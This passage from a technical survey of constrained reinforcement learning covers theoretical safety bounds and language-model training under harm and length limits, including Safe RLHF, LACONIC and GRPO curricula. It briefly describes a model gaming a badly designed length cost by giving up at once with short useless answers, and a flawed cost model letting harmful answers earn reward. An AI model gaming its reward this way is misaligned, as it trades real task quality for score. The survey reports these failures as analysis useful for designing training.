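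Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that keeps every policy feasible can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. For the search term, they use two problems that differ only in which of two attractive actions is safe. Until the agent knows which problem it faces, it can try those actions in only about a share m/ζ of episodes, and each try provides information in proportion to ζ². It therefore needs about 1/(mζ) episodes to tell which problem it faces. With m = 0.001 and ζ = 0.1, that is about 10,000 episodes, nearly all of them spent on the safe policy.

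The next table shows how the guarantees depend on what the agent knows at the start. It leaves out the size of the problem.

| Known at the start | Violations during training | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safety | Total excess grows as √K | √K |
| That some policy has margin m, but not which one | Costs minus limits, added over all episodes, stay below a constant | √K/m |
| A policy with margin m | None in expected cost | √K/ζ + 1/(mζ) |

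The middle row is a second result from Liu, Zhou and colleagues. Their algorithm starts with a much tighter limit and gradually relaxes it towards the real one. Their guarantee covers only soft violation.

Even the last row does not guarantee that every episode stays within the limit. The agent chooses at random between a policy with an expected cost of 3.5 and a new one whose expected cost may be 14, and only the average over that choice is within the limit of 4. In the 1 episode out of 21 that uses the new policy, the expected cost may be more than three times the limit. Zuo and Stradi call these constraints hard, but they apply only to expected cost.

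### Known safe actions and limits at each step

Some methods assume that the agent knows one safe action in every state instead of a whole safe policy. This helps with limits that apply at each step. If the cost of a step never exceeds 1 and the safe action has zero cost, the agent can keep the expected cost of a step within a limit of 0.1 by trying an unknown action with probability 0.1 and taking the safe action otherwise. If the actual cost of every step must stay within 0.1, a safe fallback isn't enough. The agent also needs a reason to believe that an untried action is safe, such as knowing that similar actions have similar costs.

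In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo (2026) studies an agent that must learn which actions are safe at each step. One bound on its total violation grows as H√(SAK), plus a term that doesn't depend on K. A second bound, which depends on the problem's gaps, grows only with a power of the logarithm of K. Learning may therefore involve few violations, but neither bound guarantees that there are none.

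### How far the theory reaches

The factor S makes these results useless for a robot with a camera. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) removes this factor when a limited set of features, which the agent must learn, determines the transition probabilities. The states can then be continuous. However, regret and violation grow as K^(3/4) instead of √K. Reducing the average regret per episode to a hundredth of its starting level would take about 10,000 episodes at the √K rate but 100 million at the K^(3/4) rate.

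That bound also leaves out the episodes the agent uses to learn the features. The algorithm runs 2H + 1 episodes per round, but the bound includes the reward and cost of only one. With H = 20, 40 out of every 41 episodes are missing from the violation total, so the result gives little information about safety during training.

Most of the sharpest results cover a single limit. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the work of Vaswani and colleagues to n limits, again with a generative model. Its bound grows by a factor of n under relaxed feasibility and n³ under strict feasibility, so three strict limits could need 27 times as many samples as one. The number actually needed may be lower, since the paper doesn't prove that these factors are necessary. In Zuo and Stradi's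 regret bound, the main term grows only logarithmically with the number of limits.

Other work covers agents that run forever and are judged by their average reward per step. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find that requiring strict feasibility multiplies the number of samples by 1/ζ², where ζ is now a margin per step. A margin of 2 over 20 steps is 0.1 per step, which gives the same factor of 100 as before. They too assume a generative model. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) covers agents that must explore for themselves, in problems where rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features.

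Wei, Li and Yang's algorithm returns a policy that has the agent draw one deterministic policy at the start and follow it forever. Only the average over possible draws has to meet the limit, so a patrol robot with an unlucky draw could exceed its limit permanently.

All these guarantees except Zuo's concern the expected cost of a whole episode or a long run. A budget that must hold in every episode brings the computational difficulties of the knapsack problem, even when the agent knows all the probabilities. A rule that the agent must never break is harder still to learn from samples. It corresponds to an expected-cost limit of zero, and since no policy can have a lower expected cost, ζ is also zero and the strict formula gives no finite number of episodes. Experience alone also can't show that a policy will never break the rule. After a million episodes without a collision, the chance of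 a collision could still be about 3 in a million per episode.

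## Language models trained under cost and length limits

The formulas in the last section depend on the number of states, and a language model has far too many states for those formulas to be useful. Its state is the prompt and all the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The policy is the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and an episode is usually one complete answer. If the model can use tools, an action can also be a tool call, such as a web search. Average limits, hard limits and hard exploration all occur in language model training, sometimes in the same run.

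### Safe RLHF and an average limit on harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to score highly with that model. But a single comparison mixes helpfulness with safety. If a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, detailed instructions are more helpful than a refusal but less safe.

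In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The workers then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, which predicts that people will prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability

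1 / (1 + exp(R(y′) − R(y))).

A lead of 2 points therefore means a predicted 88 per cent chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model C in the same way, with a higher cost for the more harmful answer. The safety labels set its zero point, so that harmful answers should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

Dai and colleagues first write the requirement as a hard limit, under which no answer to any prompt may cost more than zero. They consider this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

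maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ −d,

where d is a margin that the designers choose. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit.

The researchers applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. In each round, they collected new judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the chatbot. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that drew out harmful answers and added them to the training set. According to human judges, the share of harmful answers to a set of test prompts fell from 53.08 per cent before training to 2.45 per cent after the third round. The model's Elo ratings, based on the judges' head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89 per cent of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness.

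The gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new prompts and judgements. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the multiplier.

### What the average and the cost model let through

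A cost limit of zero is a hard limit when costs can't be negative, but here they can be. Suppose the margin d is 0, and out of 100 answers, 90 cost −1 and ten cost 9 each. The average cost is zero, so the chatbot meets its limit while giving ten harmful answers. A larger d makes this harder, but it doesn't cap the number of harmful answers.

The limit also applies only to the cost that the model C assigns. On test data, C correctly classified 95.6 per cent of answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, 84.5 per cent in the second and 85.9 per cent in the third, so by the end it misclassified about one answer in seven. Suppose it mistakenly gives the ten harmful answers in the example a cost of −1. The measured average drops from 0 to −1, the multiplier falls, and the limit restricts the chatbot less. If the harmful answers also earn a high reward, training will make them more common.

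The opposite error, a positive cost for harmless answers, pushes the chatbot to refuse reasonable requests. Averaging reduces random errors but not a consistent error about one kind of answer. The multiplier can't correct a consistent error because it responds only to the measured cost. This is the same problem as with badly designed costs, except that here the cost is learned. People judged the answers behind the 2.45 per cent figure, so it doesn't depend on C, but it holds only for that set of prompts. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model answers.

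Later work has tried to strengthen the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even its average limit, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two algorithms that learn from human comparisons without first fitting a reward model, and proves that they converge.

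Such methods run slightly altered versions of the policy to find out which changes people prefer, and an altered version might be more harmful than the original. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy that runs during training, including the altered ones, to meet all the harm limits. It proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability.

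### Limits that software can enforce exactly

Limits on tokens and tool calls are easier to enforce than limits on harmful content, because a program can count exactly but no program can reliably check whether a sentence is harmful. The software that runs a language model can stop it after 4,000 tokens, or block a sixth web search if the limit is five, so these limits hold in every episode. The model can plan better if it knows how much of its budget is left.

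Software can also force the output to follow a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Suppose another program expects a whole number in the form {"answer": 42}. After the model has written {"answer": 4, the next token may only be another digit or the closing bracket. A mask gives every other token zero probability, so the output always has the right form, though the number itself may be wrong.

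A grammar mask can also change which valid answer the model gives. Suppose the only valid answers are "no" and "not sure". The model starts with "no" 10 per cent of the time and "not" 90 per cent of the time, but it follows "not" with "sure" only 1 per cent of the time. Without the mask, it would write "no" about 11 times as often as "not sure". The mask blocks every continuation of "not" except "sure", so the model now answers "not sure" 90 per cent of the time. A designer could avoid this by rejecting invalid answers and trying again, but that would discard most attempts.

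Combining a grammar with a cap on length can create dead ends. Suppose a model is writing a nested list with a cap of 20 tokens. If it has used 18 and three brackets are still open, it can't close them all. The mask must therefore allow a new opening bracket only if enough tokens will remain to close every open one. The tokens the mask allows are again the safe action set, which is easy to compute because the grammar determines how many tokens the shortest ending needs.

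No program can calculate how many more tokens a model needs to solve a mathematical problem, so a cap keeps the output short but doesn't guarantee a finished answer. The software could reserve the last few tokens and make the model state a result, but that result may be a guess. The model has to learn to fit good reasoning into the available length.

### Training a model to use fewer tokens

Like Safe RLHF, *Leash* (2025) starts with a strict limit on every answer, in this case on its length. This is difficult to enforce through reinforcement learning, so *Leash* uses a multiplier to limit the average length instead. An average also lets the model use more tokens on an olympiad problem than on a simple sum. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the problem by minimising the length budget while keeping performance above a threshold, so the budget keeps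 shrinking as long as the model performs well enough.

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally why the choice of cost matters. Its method maximises the share of correct answers while keeping the average length within a budget of B tokens. The obvious cost for an answer of length L is (L − B)/B, which is negative for answers shorter than the budget. With this cost, the model soon collapsed into extremely short, useless outputs.

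Suppose B is 2,000 and the multiplier is 0.3. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, minus 0.3 times the cost. A wrong answer of 100 tokens then scores 0.285, while a wrong answer that uses the full 2,000 tokens scores 0. When the model can't solve a problem, it therefore earns more by giving up at once. Liu and colleagues replace the cost with

max(0, (L − B)/B),

so that all answers within the budget have zero cost. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores 0.85, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 1, and both wrong answers score 0.

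The multiplier still follows the true average length, so it falls to zero when the model is comfortably within its budget. It also has a ceiling, set so that a long correct answer always scores more than a short wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a cap of 4,000, that ceiling is 1. The modified cost doesn't exactly match the original problem, so the method may settle on a slightly worse policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy is at most the budget divided by the cap, but here that bound is 50 percentage points, so the experiments are much better evidence of the actual loss.

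DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, was trained for 300 steps with a cap of 4,000 tokens, then tested on four sets of mathematics problems with a cap of 32,000 tokens. The policy updates used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and compares their scores. L1-Max, Efficient-Reasoning and ThinkPrune are earlier methods for shortening answers.

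| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length cost | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| Efficient-Reasoning | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, LACONIC cut answer length by 52 per cent and lost only 0.8 points of accuracy. Plain GRPO, which has no length penalty, also cut length by a third, presumably because answers that hit the cap during training received no reward. Training with LACONIC was 19 per cent faster than with plain GRPO because the model generated fewer tokens.

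All three versions of LACONIC exceeded their budgets in the tests. They had stayed near those budgets during training, but the limit applied only to the average length over the training questions, and some of the test questions were harder. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, answers averaged 1,556 tokens on a standard set of problems and 3,976 on AIME 2024, a difficult competition for school students. A service that must keep every answer within 2,000 tokens would still need a cap, which would cut off many of the AIME answers.

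### When every answer in a group is wrong

GRPO calculates the advantage of each answer as its reward minus the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This would happen even with no token limit and nothing forbidden. The advantages are also zero if all eight are right, but then there is little left to learn.

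*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones:

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ,

where p is the chance that a single answer is right.

| Chance that one answer is right | Mixed group, 8 answers | Mixed group, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
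| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Larger groups help when success is rare, although they require many more samples, but they don't help when success is impossible. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of the 20 correct choices, except that the model chooses tokens instead of doors.

Groups without any contrast are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and in 69 per cent of the groups the answers were all right or all wrong. These problems are easy for a model of that size, so many of those groups were probably all right. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a widely used set of harder training problems, and the model failed all 32 attempts at more than half of them.

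*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO throughout training and found that relative performance was lower when the share of all-wrong problems was higher, with a correlation of −0.86. The all-wrong groups may not have caused the lower performance, since a weaker model also gets more problems wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends recording the share of groups without contrast from the first training step, because learning can stop without obvious signs.

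A length limit can also produce all-wrong groups. If a problem takes 6,000 tokens to solve and the cap is 4,000, every attempt fails. Qu and colleagues warn that short caps make easy problems look hard, but they found that models usually learn to shorten their reasoning on such problems without special help. To study exploration alone, they chose problems that the model failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens. Rerunning a failed problem with a much higher cap is a simple way to tell whether the length limit or hard exploration caused the failure.

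Length costs can also do harm when every answer in a group is wrong. Many versions of GRPO, including the one in LACONIC, divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight answers are wrong, four of them exceed a budget of 2,000 tokens by 1,000, and the multiplier is 0.1. The four long answers score −0.05 and the others score 0. After the division, the long answers have an advantage of −1 and the others +1, the same as if the shorter answers had been right and the longer ones wrong. This small penalty therefore pushes the model strongly towards shorter answers on problems where it may need to think longer.

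### Learning from failures

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* gets a gradient from an all-wrong group by giving each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. Wrong answers then become less likely, but the model still has no example of a right one.

*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how wrong answers differ. Hard problems often stay unsolved for many steps and then suddenly become solvable. Before this change, the model tended to be more uncertain near the beginning of its wrong answers, meaning that it gave substantial probability to several continuations. The paper's method, NAPO, calculates the ratio of the uncertainty in the first fifth of an answer to the average for the whole answer. When every answer in a group is wrong, NAPO penalises those with a higher ratio more strongly,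 on the theory that the model can still change course there.

With up to 256 attempts per problem, NAPO solved 10.0 percentage points more of AIME 2024 and 6.6 points more of AIME 2025, or three and two more problems, since each competition has 30. Some of the evidence for the uncertainty signal is also thin. Zhu and colleagues continued training twice from the same point and called the run with more early uncertainty the good one. On average, that run gained 120 newly solved training problems but lost the ability to solve 116 others, a net gain of 4. The other run gained 118 and lost 103, a net gain of 15.

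Qu and colleagues found that standard ways to encourage exploration did not help the model solve hard problems. An entropy bonus left about as many unsolved as ordinary training did and made the model's choices increasingly random. Larger updates for rare successes had the same effect. Rewarding the model if at least one of several attempts was right made results worse. This reward can't help when every attempt fails, and when one succeeds, it weakens the contrast between that success and the failures.

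### Do easier problems help?

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether it helps to add easier problems to the training set. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a puzzle in which the model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. When the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the path. Its success rate stayed at zero throughout training with a version of GRPO and with three more elaborate methods, including two that reward individual steps. The step rewards failed because they measured whether a step raised the chance of success, and that chance was zero before and after every step.

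The researchers then made half of the training graphs easier, with five branches of five nodes each, and the same simple algorithm learned to solve the large, hard ones. Adding graphs with two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, did not help. On graphs with two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, and on graphs with very short branches it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither habit works on the large graphs. Mixing all the sizes also worked, so a designer doesn't need to know the right difficulty in advance.

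Qu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. Adding easier problems sped up early progress on the hard set, but the share of hard problems solved then levelled off below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to interference, in which the model keeps improving on problems it can already solve and makes less progress on the others. In a small test with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, while a closely related one helped slightly.

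That test suggests how both results can be true. A graph with five branches requires the same search as one with ten, whereas training on an easy algebra problem may teach a model nothing useful for a hard geometry problem. Prakash and Buvanesh caution that their finding may not extend to mathematics or programming.

### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues recommend starting the model closer to the goal, as the curriculum for Generals.io did. They add the first part of a human solution to the prompt, and the model continues from there. For each problem they use the shortest opening that lets the model succeed at least once, and half the training problems have no such help. The model trains only to complete the human text, not to imitate it. The model solved 10 per cent more of the hard training problems without help, and training raised its accuracy on recent competition problems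 from 48 per cent to as much as 58 per cent.

The gain without help seems to depend on the model revisiting the opening it was given. When Qu and colleagues told it not to repeat or refer to that text, it solved more problems with help but fewer without. They argue that revisiting the early steps teaches the model to reach useful intermediate points by itself.

A fixed opening gives too much help as the model improves, and eventually every answer in a group is right. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) adjusts the opening's length during training so that about half the attempts succeed, which gives the most contrast between right and wrong answers. Every ten updates, a controller lengthens the openings if the success rate is below 50 per cent and shortens them if it is above. In the last fifth of training, the openings shrink to nothing. A Lagrange multiplier uses the same kind of feedback,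 but this controller regulates difficulty rather than enforcing a limit on behaviour.

The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's results on 1,000 hard problems it had not trained on. All the trained versions used the same amount of computation, apart from a one-off measurement of difficulty for the controller.

| Training | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 30.1% |
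| GRPO, groups of 16 | 31.7% |
| GRPO without the unsolved problems | 30.8% |
| Openings of fixed length | 36.2% |
| Openings adjusted during training | 48.2% |

Doubling the group size barely helped, which is consistent with the formula for mixed groups. The adjusted openings also led to shorter answers, about 4,400 tokens compared with 7,900 for ordinary GRPO, although training did not penalise length. Beliaev suggests that ordinary GRPO solves hard problems mainly through long, lucky attempts. If so, poor exploration may cause some of the excess length that budgets are meant to remove.

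The gains were smaller for larger models, at 22 percentage points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 9 for one with 4 billion. The method also needs a reference solution to every training problem and a reliable way to check answers. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) offers an alternative for problems without a reference solution. When every attempt in a group fails, its method uses the extra attempts to try a different strategy, which recovers more correct answers than repeating the usual one.

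Partial solutions don't completely remove the exploration difficulty. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B failed some of the training problems in all 16 attempts. After training, it could solve about 22 per cent of those problems when given 16 attempts and no help.
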